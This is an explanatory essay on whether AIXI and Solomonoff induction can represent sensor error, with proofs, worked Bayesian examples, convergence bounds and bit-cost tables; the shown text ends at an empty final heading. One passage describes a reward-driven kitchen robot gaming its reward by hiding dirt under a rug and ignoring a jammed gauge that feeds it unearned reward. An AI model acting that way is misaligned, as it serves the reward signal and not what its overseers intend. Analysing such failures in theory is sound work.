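# Can AIXI and Solomonoff Induction Handle Sensory Error and the Gap Between Model and World?

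## What AIXI predicts, and where a sensory error can enter

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence. It takes every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by weighted vote. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous in the early 1970s. AIXI is an imaginary agent that Marcus Hutter built on this method in the early 2000s. It predicts the results of each course of action in much the same way, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly, but researchers use them as definitions of ideal prediction and ideal action.

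AIXI and Solomonoff induction both predict incoming data, which come from instruments that can give wrong readings. Can an agent defined this way treat a reading as mistaken, and does it model the world or only its own inputs?

Writers on reasoning often describe the gap between a model and the world as the difference between the map and the territory. The territory is the world, a map is someone's description of it, and where they disagree, the map is wrong. A thermometer stuck at 20°C in a freezing room gives its owner a wrong map, but the owner can discover the error by noticing frost on the window.

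### Predicting a sequence

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe Solomonoff's method as a combination of Bayesian reasoning with algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object. The construction starts from a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. This one reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, and it never erases what it has written. Now feed it coin flips instead of a program. Any particular program of length $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a program one bit longer is half as likely. The probability that the machine's output begins with a given string $x$ is then

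$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine, $p$ runs over the programs that make $U$ print something beginning with $x$, the star stands for whatever comes after $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. (Each program counts only up to the last bit that $U$ has to read before it has printed all of $x$; otherwise the sum would count the same program again with every useless ending.) $M$ is the universal prior.

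To predict the next symbol $x_{t+1}$ after the data $x_1 \dots x_t$, divide the weight of the longer string by the weight of the shorter one:

$$M(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \dots x_t) = \frac{M(x_1 \dots x_t x_{t+1})}{M(x_1 \dots x_t)}$$

A toy case with three programs shows how Solomonoff induction makes predictions. Program A is 5 bits long and prints 010101 and so on forever. Program B is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. Program C is 4 bits long and prints only 0s. C starts with the most weight, 1/16, compared with 1/32 for A and 1/256 for B. Suppose the data are 0, 1, 0, 1. C contradicts the second symbol and is permanently eliminated. A and B both match the data, so the ratio of their weights remains eight to one. A prints 0 next and B prints 1, so the predicted probability of a 0 is 8/9. Full Solomonoff induction works the same way, but with infinitely many programs.

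Some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but towards neither continuation of $x$, and so

$$M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x)$$

where an ordinary probability measure would have an equals sign. A probability assignment that leaks in this way is a semimeasure. Some authors have tried to give the leak a meaning, for instance as the probability that the data come to an end. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards it as mainly a formal necessity, and the reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Take any computable rule for predicting bits. At each step, work out which bit the rule considers no more likely than not, and make that the next bit of the sequence. The resulting sequence is itself computable, and the rule never learns it. No computable predictor can therefore learn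 every computable pattern. Levin's answer was to admit the machines that stall, because a computer can list all machines, stalling ones included, while it cannot list only the ones that never stall. The enlarged class has a universal member, $M$. The price is that one can only approximate its predictions: a computation can produce guesses that settle on the right value in the end, without anyone being able to tell how far off the current guess is.

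There is a limit to how much worse Solomonoff induction can predict than any predictor in its mixture. A predictor's score at each step is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that came next, so a confident mistake adds many bits. If a predictor has a share $w$ of the mixture's initial weight, then on any data the mixture's total score exceeds that predictor's by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. This is because the mixture assigns every string at least $w$ times the probability that the predictor assigns it, and taking logarithms turns that factor into an added constant. For an initial weight of $2^{-100}$, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the data run. If the data come from a computable probability distribution, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to that distribution's probabilities.

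Those guarantees cover only the symbols, not what lies behind them. If the symbols come from a broken thermometer, success means predicting its readings. The formula outputs a probability for the next symbol. A program in the formula may well contain something that deserves to be called a cause, but it keeps or loses weight solely by what it prints. Popular accounts sometimes describe the method more ambitiously. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, a lay introduction, says it takes in observations and returns the rule that created them, that is, their causes.

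### From prediction to action

An agent needs more than a forecast, because what it sees next depends on what it does. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides the interaction between agent and environment into cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. An environment is formally a rule that gives the probability of each percept based on the past percepts and actions. The agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it assigns nonzero prior probability.

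Hutter describes the agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and the other carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. In this theory, "the world" is represented on the environment's work tape, where an environment program may simulate rooms, weather or other people. Quantities on that tape are hidden states. They influence the percepts, but the agent can read only the percepts themselves.

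Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compresses the whole agent into a single line, which he calls somewhat simplified. With one letter for each percept, it reads:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,e_{1:m}\,=\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last, so $m$ is the agent's lifetime. The letters $a$, $e$ and $r$ stand for an action, a percept and the reward contained in that percept, with the cycle as a subscript. The sequences $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are all the actions and all the percepts from the first cycle to the last. As before, $U$ is a universal machine, and $q$ is a program for an environment that takes in actions and prints percepts.

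The line is easiest to read from the right. The last sum collects every environment program that, fed with the actions $a_{1:m}$, prints exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$, and weighs each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$ as before. The percepts up to cycle $k-1$ have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong contributes nothing. The percepts from cycle $k$ onwards are still open, and the sums over $e$ run through all the possibilities. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each $\max$ stands for the assumption that the agent will choose as well as it can at that later step too, given what it will have seen by then. Finally, $\arg\max$ picks the present action for which the whole expression comes out largest. (Hutter leaves out the division by the weight of the history so far. It would be the same for every candidate action and could not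 change the choice.)

### What AIXI can and cannot doubt

The condition under the last sum is that a program must reproduce the agent's percepts exactly. A program that would have printed a different image at cycle 40 has no weight at cycle 41 or any later cycle.

AIXI and Solomonoff induction both condition on every percept as certain. A human scientist can discard a suspicious measurement and fit her theory to the rest, but neither formula has an operation that deletes a percept or marks it as doubtful. Both leave open what caused the percept. Suppose the camera delivers a red image. A program that simulates a red wall and a clean lens outputs a red image, and so does a program that simulates a green wall and a lens with a red tint, so both remain possible. The red image rules out any program that outputs a green one at that step.

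In the toy case with three programs, for example, a fifth symbol of 1 eliminates program A and leaves all the weight on B, which prints 0101 followed by 1s. B could describe a lamp that blinked twice and then stayed on, or it could equally describe a lamp that keeps blinking in front of a jammed sensor. B prints the observed fifth percept, 1, under either interpretation.

Rewards arrive on the same tape as observations, as part of the same percept, and AIXI's formula adds them up as received. The formula has no symbol for a "true" reward that might differ from the number received.

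### Three places for an error

Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO. A camera and a microphone supply the observations. The reward combines the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with praise and punishment from a teacher. Suppose the teacher wants the robot to keep a kitchen clean. Things can go wrong in three places, and arguments about whether AIXI can handle error often shift between them.

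An error can arise between the world and the percept, as when grease on a camera lens makes a clean floor look dirty. AIXI must take the dirty-looking picture as given, but a program can account for it. One part of the program represents the floor's hidden state. Another part, the sensor model, turns that state into a picture and adds the grease. For AIXI, believing that its camera is faulty means giving high weight to programs whose sensor model includes a fault.

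An error can also arise after a percept arrives, in the agent's stored record of it. For example, a camera may deliver a good picture, but an overheated memory chip later flips some of the stored bits. AIXI's formula excludes this kind of error because the history it uses is the history that took place. Hutter credits AIXI with "perfect memory" of the entire interaction. Corrupted memory is a problem for physical machines that approximate AIXI, and it raises separate difficulties about agents that are part of the world they model.

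The remaining gap lies between the percept and what the designer wanted the agent to care about. If a teacher gives a reward whenever the floor looks clean, a robot with a clean lens and sound memory still learns to sweep the dirt under the rug. Every percept is accurate, so AIXI has no faulty reading to correct. It may even have an excellent model of the floor that includes the dirt under the rug. But the square bracket in the formula contains rewards and no term for the floor. Hutter gave the agent a reward channel because he expected humans to be part of its environment and to use the channel to tell it what is good and what is wrong. That works as long as the rewards match what the humans want, and a better model of the kitchen does not ensure that they match.

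One broken part can create more than one gap. If the battery gauge jams at "full", the robot's observations of its battery are wrong, which is an error between world and percept. If the designers also compute the reward from the gauge, the robot collects reward for charge it does not have. It could then diagnose the jammed gauge correctly and still have no reason, under its own formula, to have it repaired.

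### The worry about a crackpot AIXI

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed whether AIXI would blame its senses too readily. The thread began in August 2012 under aaronsw's post *A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry*. One commenter responded to a remark by another user, private_messaging, that the method would end up modelling a crackpot scientist. Such a person picks the simplest theory, finds that the data do not fit, and from then on distrusts the data, no matter how much comes in.

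As a third participant pointed out, the remark was originally about how the length of a program depends on the universal machine, much as the length of a text depends on the language. Changing the machine can lengthen a description by some constant, and private_messaging complained that this constant might run to kilobits, enough to favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of more than $2^{1000}$. Sterkenburg confirms that, for one particular sequence, the difference between the shortest descriptions on two machines can be arbitrarily large.

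The commenter gave the remark a new sense, which is the one that matters for sensory error. The universal prior penalizes length so heavily that twenty extra bits, which can encode very little, cut a program's weight by a factor of about a million. The commenter also quoted Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis had developed the philosophical side of Hutter's theory, as saying that only the shortest program has much influence on the prior. A correct but elaborate theory of the world could therefore lose to a crude one combined with the assumption that the senses are noisy or systematically wrong. In the commenter's example, AIXI concludes that a random string generator intermittently takes over its input. If the correct theory needs a megabit more to write down, it starts out behind by a factor of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and AIXI might settle on the crude theory and attribute every mismatch to bad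 sense data.

The commenter did not claim to have proved this and said it might not be a problem. The replies focused on how many bits it takes to encode the excuse itself. The worry remains even if the prior is not described in terms of simplicity. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains why Solomonoff's method predicts well, because the same family of priors can be written as weighted mixtures with no mention of program length. But infinitely many hypotheses still have to share a total weight of at most one, so most must start with far less weight than a few others. If one of those few can explain away whatever contradicts it, its larger initial weight looks dangerous.

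The worry combines three questions. The first is whether AIXI's hypotheses can represent a sensory error at all. The second is whether the agent, given enough data, can identify a reading as an error and tell a faulty sensor from a strange world. The third is whether it would care about the world behind the reading. This is separate from the second because an agent might know exactly how its camera images are wrong and still act only to get a particular image. The commenter assumed that the answer to the first question is yes, and that some of AIXI's programs include unreliable senses.

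## Proofs that noisy observation is inside the hypothesis class

That assumption needs a proof, because AIXI's formula seems to contradict it. The last sum in the formula is over programs, and a program given the same actions always prints the same percepts. Readers often conclude that AIXI assumes the world is deterministic and is uncertain only about which deterministic world it is in. If so, AIXI could not represent a camera with random static, and we should not expect it to cope with one.

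The formula contains only deterministic programs, but the conclusion does not follow. Hutter pointed out in 2003 that a probability distribution over deterministic environments can mean that the environment behaves randomly, that it is deterministic but the agent cannot tell which environment it faces, or both. The agent's forecasts are the same in each case. Similarly, someone predicting a coin toss gives heads a probability of one half whether the coin is still in the air or has already landed out of sight.

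### How deterministic programs add up to noise

The universal machine reads its program one bit at a time, so a program can consist of a header that sets up a calculation, followed by bits that the calculation reads as it runs. For example, a header of $c$ bits can make the machine copy all further input to its output, so every string of $n$ bits has a program of length $c+n$.

Suppose the data are $n$ tosses of a fair coin. Exactly one copying program of length $c+n$ fits them, with weight $2^{-(c+n)}$. Adding a bit to the end of that program makes it print that bit next. The two possible extensions each have half the weight, so the copying programs together give the next toss a probability of one half, even though each program is deterministic. Coin tosses almost never have a description much shorter than themselves, so another program will almost never have much more weight than this group.

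A different header can produce a fault that occurs 10% of the time. It reads the incoming bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, stops as soon as the digits determine whether the number is above or below 0.1, and flips the sensor's reading if the number is below. It repeats this with fresh bits for each new reading. At each step, exactly a tenth of the weight belongs to continuations that flip the reading.

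To learn about a noisy sensor, a predictor has to reserve a fixed share of its weight for the group of programs that together behave like that sensor. A universal machine does this for every computable kind of noise. It is not enough for every noisy string to have some program that prints it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) considers a machine that can only copy its input. This machine gives every string a positive probability, but it gives $n$ zeros in a row the probability $2^{-n}$, and after a million zeros it still gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being a 1.

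### The equivalence theorem

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved this in a few lines. Number all the machines of the kind that read and write one bit at a time, and let $I(i)$ be the header that makes the universal machine imitate machine $i$. Every program that prints anything consists of such a header and a remainder, and its length is the sum of the two lengths. The weight of each header can therefore be taken outside the sum over remainders:

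$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\, \lambda_i(x)$$

Here $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that machine $i$, fed coin flips, prints something that begins with $x$. No header is the beginning of another, so the headers' weights sum to at most one.

The proof also needs a lemma about which distributions appear on the right. For every semimeasure that a computer can approximate from below, some machine fed with coin flips produces exactly that distribution of outputs. The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible string, with lengths equal to the probabilities. The machine treats its random input as a point in the interval and prints the string whose segment contains the point. These semimeasures include every computable probability distribution, so $M$, which is defined as a sum over deterministic programs, is also a weighted average over stochastic environments.

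Conversely, any weighted average that gives every such semimeasure a positive weight is the prior of some universal machine, provided a computer can approximate the weights from below. The construction splits each weight into powers of one half and gives the semimeasure a header for each power. A weight of 3/8, for instance, splits into 1/4 and 1/8, so its semimeasure gets one header of two bits and another of three. Because the weights sum to at most one, there are enough headers of the required lengths. The two constructions therefore define the same set of priors.

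A weaker version, known since Levin's work around 1970, compares $M$ with an average that gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. The two differ by at most a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter give the intuition with two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. A person who is 60% confident that the cat is behind the first door holds a probabilistic view, although each possible arrangement is fixed. Wood and his co-authors removed the constant factor by allowing weights other than $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so that the prior of a given machine exactly equals some weighted average.

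The theorem has limits, but none affects the noisy sensor case. It excludes the empty string, to which $M$ assigns probability one and the average assigns less, so the two can differ in how they normalize the first prediction. It also leaves out some predictors that are just as good. Wood and colleagues show that after $n$ symbols every Solomonoff prior must leak at least a share $c\,2^{-K(n)}$ of its weight, for some constant $c$, because there are always programs that imitate another program for $n$ symbols and then stop. A predictor that splits its weight evenly over the first symbol with no leak, and otherwise behaves like $M$, therefore cannot be a Solomonoff prior. But the standard convergence proofs still apply to it, as they do to $M$, because they require only that, for every environment in the class, the predictor gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that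 the environment gives it.

Young recently extended the theorem to averages of universal averages and found that these are also Solomonoff priors. So an agent that is unsure both how often its sensor fails and how to spread its belief over the possible failure rates does not need a larger hypothesis class.

The proof by Wood and his co-authors covers sequences without actions, but AIXI needs environments that respond to its actions. Hutter (2011) states the corresponding result for such environments in *Universal Learning Theory*. Each program receives the actions on an extra tape and must print each percept before it can read the next action. The sum over these programs again matches a weighted average over stochastic environments, now conditioned on the actions. Hutter therefore remarks, beside the one-line formula for AIXI, that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic ones and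 so "automatically included".

### A hidden process and its sensor as one environment

The theorem covers any computable distribution over percepts. It remains to check that "a world plus a faulty sensor" is such a distribution. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at step $t$, for example the true condition of the kitchen floor. Let a rule $P$ give the probability of each sequence of hidden states, given the actions, and let a sensor model $s$ give the probability of each percept, given the hidden state. The probability of a sequence of percepts is then

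$$\nu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{h_{1:n}} P(h_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \prod_{t=1}^{n} s(e_t \mid h_t)$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible hidden history by the probability that the sensor would turn that history into the observed percepts, then adds up the results. If there are finitely many hidden states and both probabilities are computable, a computer can calculate the sum, so $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class. With infinitely many hidden states, a computer can still approximate the sum from below by adding one term after another, which is enough for $\nu$ to belong to Levin's enlarged class.

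The sensor model can be more complex than the one in this formula. It can depend on earlier states and on the agent's actions, so it can describe grease that builds up on the lens over a week of frying and disappears when the robot wipes it. It can also describe a random error, such as occasional static, or a systematic one, such as a permanent red tint.

The combined environment $\nu$ also keeps a reasonable share of the prior weight. By the standard rules for Kolmogorov complexity, its complexity is at most that of the hidden process plus that of the sensor model, plus a constant for the instructions that join them. If the hidden process and the sensor model are both simple, $\nu$ is simple too.

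### A worked example

Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability and never changes. At each step a sensor reports the bit, but it has a 10% chance of reporting the wrong value, independently of its earlier errors. The agent receives the readings 1, 1, 0, 1.

If the hidden bit is 1, the sensor was right three times and wrong once, in that order, and the probability of these readings is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729. If the hidden bit is 0, the sensor was wrong three times and right once, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009. The prior odds were even, so the odds for 1 are now 0.0729 to 0.0009, or 81 to 1. The next reading is a 1 either because the bit is 1 and the sensor works, or because the bit is 0 and the sensor fails:

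$$\frac{81}{82} \times 0.9 + \frac{1}{82} \times 0.1 = \frac{73}{82} \approx 0.89$$

Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by nine and each reading of 0 divides them by nine:

| Readings so far | Odds that the hidden bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1 | 81 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 81 to 1 | 0.89 |

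The third reading was an error if and only if the hidden bit is 1. The agent therefore assigns a probability of 81/82, or almost 99%, to its own percept at step three being wrong. The 0 still counts as evidence. Without it, the three readings of 1 would have given odds of 729 to 1 that the hidden bit is 1, rather than 81 to 1.

Each program in this group contains a value for the hidden bit and a fixed list of the steps at which the sensor fails. After four readings, the remaining programs have either a hidden 1 and a single failure at step three, or a hidden 0 and failures at steps one, two and four. The first set has 81 times the total weight of the second. Although all these programs are deterministic, the agent makes the same calculation a statistician would make for a noisy sensor.

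In the example, the agent knew the error rate and that there was a hidden bit. Full Solomonoff induction assumes neither. Its mixture contains infinitely many environments, including this one and another where the hidden bit is reversed and the sensor is wrong 90% of the time. These two environments predict exactly the same readings.

### What convergence guarantees

Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 also limits the total error of the predictions along the way. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution of a sequence of bits, and write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$. As Hutter states the theorem,

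$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu) + O(1)$$

The square measures how far the predicted probability of a 1 at step $t$ is from the true probability. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sequences the source might produce, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the source. The infinite sum has a finite bound, so the differences shrink to zero with probability one.

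The proof starts from the limit on how far $M$'s score can fall behind that of any predictor in its mixture. The true distribution $\mu$ is one of those predictors, with a weight of at least $2^{-K(\mu)-c}$ for some constant $c$, so in natural logarithms

$$\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})} \le (K(\mu)+c) \ln 2$$

for every string of every length. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, so the left side splits into a sum with one term for each step. Averaged over the source, each term becomes a relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative. For bits, relative entropy is always at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Twice the total squared error up to step $n$ is therefore at most $(K(\mu)+c)\ln 2$. As $n$ does not appear in that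 bound, it also holds for the infinite sum.

Suppose a noisy source takes 100 bits to describe. Ignoring the constant, the expected total squared error is at most about 35. Each step at which the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is below 3,500, no matter how long the data sequence is. Nobody can say in advance when these steps will occur.

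If the hidden bit in the example is 1, the predicted probability of another 1 converges to 0.9. It does not converge to 1 because the method can learn how often the sensor fails, but individual failures cannot be predicted. Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses when a predictor has to name the next symbol. Over a million readings, a predictor that knew the true probabilities would guess wrong about 100,000 times. If the source takes 100 bits to describe, the bound allows a universal predictor up to roughly 5,400 more wrong guesses.

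Suppose a sensor has never failed and has printed only 1s. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the probability $M$ assigns to a 0 after $n$ readings is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This probability becomes tiny but never reaches zero, and it rises slightly when $n$ is easy to describe. A glitch after exactly 1,000,000 readings is more probable under $M$ than one after 982,093, because a short program can stop printing 1s at a round number, while a program that stops at 982,093 has to spell the number out.

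Convergence "with probability one" allows for exceptions. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, reports that convergence can fail even on sequences that pass every computable test of randomness, at least for some choices of universal machine. The exceptions together have probability zero, so they hardly matter for a real sensor.

A more serious gap is that the weight need not concentrate on the true hypothesis. Hutter notes in his survey of universal learning that it may stay spread out if other hypotheses make predictions that become indistinguishable from the true ones. An agent can predict a noisy camera's output perfectly without determining what is in front of the camera. Convergence therefore leaves open the second question, whether the agent can identify an error as an error.

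### Agents that choose their own data

A similar theorem shows that, whatever actions the agent takes, the predicted probabilities of the resulting percepts converge to the true ones. The proof is almost the same because it treats the actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators", only as given conditions. Convergence also holds for forecasts several steps ahead, and even an unbounded number of steps ahead, though it can then be slow.

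This is less than AIXI needs. AIXI chooses an action by comparing the expected results of each available one, but it only collects data about the actions it takes. Suppose the kitchen robot gives high probability to the false hypothesis that wiping the lens would wreck the camera, and so never wipes it. Its predictions of greasy images become excellent, as the theorem guarantees, but it keeps its false belief about wiping because it never tests it. A passive predictor does not have this problem, since it sees the same data whatever it predicts.

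Hutter writes that convergence of the predictions is not sufficient to show that AIXI comes to behave like an agent that knows the true environment, and that no active agent can satisfy a bound like the one for wrong guesses. For example, a robot might have to press one of two unlabelled switches, one of which permanently ends all reward. Whichever switch the robot's rule selects, there is an equally simple environment in which that switch is the fatal one. An agent that knew the environment would press the safe switch, but an agent that has to learn can lose all reward in its first cycle, before any data could have helped.

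The results for noise are partial. Six years later, Hutter considered observations containing irrelevant noise, which neither affects rewards nor carries information about future observations. He says it is easy to see that this noise does not harm Solomonoff prediction if it comes from a computable distribution. For AIXI, he says that this "likely transfers", and he lists the general question of complex but irrelevant inputs as an open problem. So AIXI can represent a noisy sensor and will learn to predict the readings that its own behaviour leads to, but there is no comparable proof that it will act well on them.

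### Noise at the edge of the class

All of these results require a computable source, and truly random noise can meet this requirement because only its probability distribution has to be computable. If quantum events in a camera chip produce truly random static, then with probability one no program can print the resulting sequence. The bound on total error for a deterministic source is proportional to the complexity of the sequence itself, which is infinite here, so it gives no guarantee. The bound for a stochastic source depends instead on the complexity of the distribution, which can be small. For example, "flip each reading independently with probability 0.1" is a short description of the noise, even though no finite description specifies the full list of flips.

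The error rate itself might be a number that no program can compute. Almost all real numbers are of this kind, and a sensor's error rate has no particular reason to be an exception. The environment is then missing from the mixture. Still, a computable predictor can learn the rate from the data. Laplace's rule, which averages over all possible rates, gives the next reading a probability of $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ of being a 1 after $s$ ones and $f$ zeros. After 90 ones and 10 zeros, that is 91/102, or about 0.89. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound for such cases:

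$$D_n(\mu, M) \le D_n(\mu, \xi) + K(\xi) \ln 2 + O(1)$$

$D_n$ is the total relative entropy over the first $n$ steps, $\mu$ is any source, computable or not, and $\xi$ is any computable mixture. Laplace's rule is one such mixture, and its $K(\xi)$ is small. For an error rate near 10%, its total relative entropy is about ten bits after a million readings, and each doubling of the data adds about half a bit. An uncomputable error rate therefore does almost no harm. The total error is no longer guaranteed to be finite, but the average error per reading still goes to zero.

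A distortion that follows an uncomputable rule is worse. For example, a sensor might flip its reading at step $t$ exactly when program number $t$, in a list of all computer programs, eventually halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every $t$. The fault is systematic, but no hypothesis in AIXI's class describes its rule, so AIXI cannot learn it from any amount of data. Hutter regards the computable class as large enough for practical purposes because it contains all of today's valid physical theories, which would make such a sensor only a thought experiment. But the problem also arises within the theory of AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable, so if a second AIXI controlled the camera, the first would face a sensor outside its hypothesis class. Hutter raises the same difficulty for games between two such agents and considers it unsolved.

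On these data, $M$ scores at most a fixed number of bits worse than an observer who mistakes the systematic fault for a random one. Its mixture includes such an observer, a predictor that treats the flips as random and estimates their frequency as it goes along. The bound on how much worse $M$ can score than any predictor in its mixture holds for every sequence, including those from sources outside the class.

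## The price in bits of explaining data as sensor error

The commenter's crude theory, which attributes every mismatch to sensor error, is initially a million bits shorter than the correct one. Whether it remains shorter overall depends on how many bits it needs to describe those supposed errors.

### What a list of errors costs

Others in the thread replied that attributing data to sensor error makes the program longer. A hypothesis of the form "simple model plus random errors" still has to print the agent's exact history, so its program must contain the errors. One participant described such a program as the simple model followed by a list of exceptions: bit N is 1, bit N+1 is 1, bit N+2 is 0. The participant estimated that even if the correct theory were a megabyte more complex than the simple model, that would no longer rule it out once the agent had seen a couple of megabytes of data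 that the simple model gets wrong.

A short calculation gives the cost of the list. Suppose a theory predicts $n$ observed bits correctly except for a fraction $e$, and the errors fall at random. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, explain how to describe such a sequence briefly, with a biased coin as their example. State how many errors there are, which takes on the order of $\log n$ bits. Then take all the sequences with that many errors, in alphabetical order, and give the position of the actual one. There are about $2^{nH(e)}$ of them, so the position takes about $nH(e)$ bits, where

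$$H(e) = e \log_2 \frac{1}{e} + (1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

is the binary entropy function. With high probability, no description is much shorter.

The theory's forecasts give the same number. A theory that gives each reading a 1% chance of being wrong needs $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits to record an error and 0.0145 bits to record a correct reading. On average there are 99 correct readings for every error, and recording all 100 takes about 8.1 bits, or 0.081 bits for every bit observed.

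If the rival theory is one megabit longer but predicts every bit correctly, the two theories become equally probable after 1,000,000 / 0.0808, or about 12.4 million, observed bits. That is roughly half of one uncompressed colour picture with a million pixels. Beyond that point, every 124 additional bits multiply the odds in the rival's favour by about a thousand.

| Share of bits the short theory gets wrong | Cost per observed bit | Cost per error | Observed bits until the longer theory draws level |
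|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 4.7 | 2.1 million |
| 1% | 0.081 | 8.1 | 12.4 million |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 11.4 | 88 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.0000214 | 21.4 | 47 billion |

A rare error takes more bits to encode than a common one because it could have occurred in more places. But rare errors also take longer to appear, so a crude theory that is almost right can remain more probable than a more accurate one for a very long time.

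The table assumes that errors occur independently, but in the commenter's example a random string generator intermittently takes over the input. Suppose it does so 2% of the time, in long unbroken stretches. Marking where each stretch begins and ends takes few bits, but every bit inside a stretch is random and takes a full bit to encode. Treating the stretches as sensor error therefore adds about 0.02 bits per observed bit. A theory that predicts the stretches but is one megabit longer gives an equally short total description after about 50 million observed bits.

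### When the sensor really is noisy

The comparison so far assumes that the longer theory makes no errors. If the sensor errs 1% of the time, even the true theory has to include a list of those errors. Suppose the short theory leaves 2% of the bits unexplained. Listing them takes $H(0.02) = 0.141$ bits per observed bit, compared with 0.081 for the true theory, so the true theory saves only 0.061 bits per observed bit. The two total lengths become equal after about 16.5 million observed bits.

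Until then, the commenter's fear is partly justified. If these were the only two theories, the agent would attribute mismatches to sensor error for the first 16 million bits, even though half of them are really facts about the world. This would hurt its predictions only slightly, since it would predict about 98% of the bits correctly when the best possible score is 99%.

AIXI will often do better than this comparison suggests, because its hypothesis class also contains theories of intermediate length and accuracy. If a 1,000-bit addition to a short theory cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.9%, the shorter description of the errors offsets the addition's length after about 149,000 observed bits. AIXI can learn a megabit theory piece by piece if it is made of such additions, but not if its parts explain nothing until all of them are in place.

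### An agent that forgives mismatches

The commenter's worry applied if hypotheses were allowed "some margin of error" in the comparison with the data, which the commenter thought they should be, given the gap between map and territory. The worry is correct for an agent built that way. Suppose an agent keeps every program that matches at least 98% of its history, weights each one by length alone, and applies no penalty for mismatches. A short theory that gets 1% of the bits wrong then keeps its lead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forever.

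Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, study a rule of this kind, which selects the simplest string that differs from the data in at most a chosen fraction of places. If that fraction is one half, the rule is useless. At least half the bits in any binary string are the same, so an agent using the rule could treat any history as a row of identical bits seen through a bad sensor.

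The rule works much better when the tolerance equals the sensor's true error rate, but the forgiving agent must first obtain that rate. The commenter saw a trade-off between short theories that predict many errors and long theories that predict few, and asked how much error to allow. AIXI does not need a separate setting for this, because $H(e)$ determines how much extra program length a reduction in errors justifies. AIXI can also learn the error rate from the data, which takes about a dozen bits.

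### Systematic errors cost bits once

One rule, perhaps a few hundred bits long, can describe a camera's permanent red tint, however many pictures the camera takes. This fixed length helps when the fault is real, because a true theory of the room plus a rule for the tint is only slightly longer than the theory of the room alone. A small improvement in fit is then enough to offset the extra length.

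A regular pattern also shortens the description of a sensor error that never happened. Suppose a crude theory fails on one reading in a hundred, and someone adds the rule that the sensor flips every hundredth reading. If the failures keep to that schedule, the rule adds perhaps 30 bits in total, and a longer theory that predicts the same readings will always have a lower weight, however much data arrives. If the failures depart from the schedule, the program needs an exception for each departure, and its length starts to grow again.

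The crackpot in private_messaging's remark attributed contrary evidence to a conspiracy. A theory that specifies which readings the conspirators will fake, and how, needs a long description. The theory that they can fake anything is short, but it spreads its probability over every possible reading, so it loses bits on each actual reading, just as the random string generator does.

### Is an exact fit overfitting?

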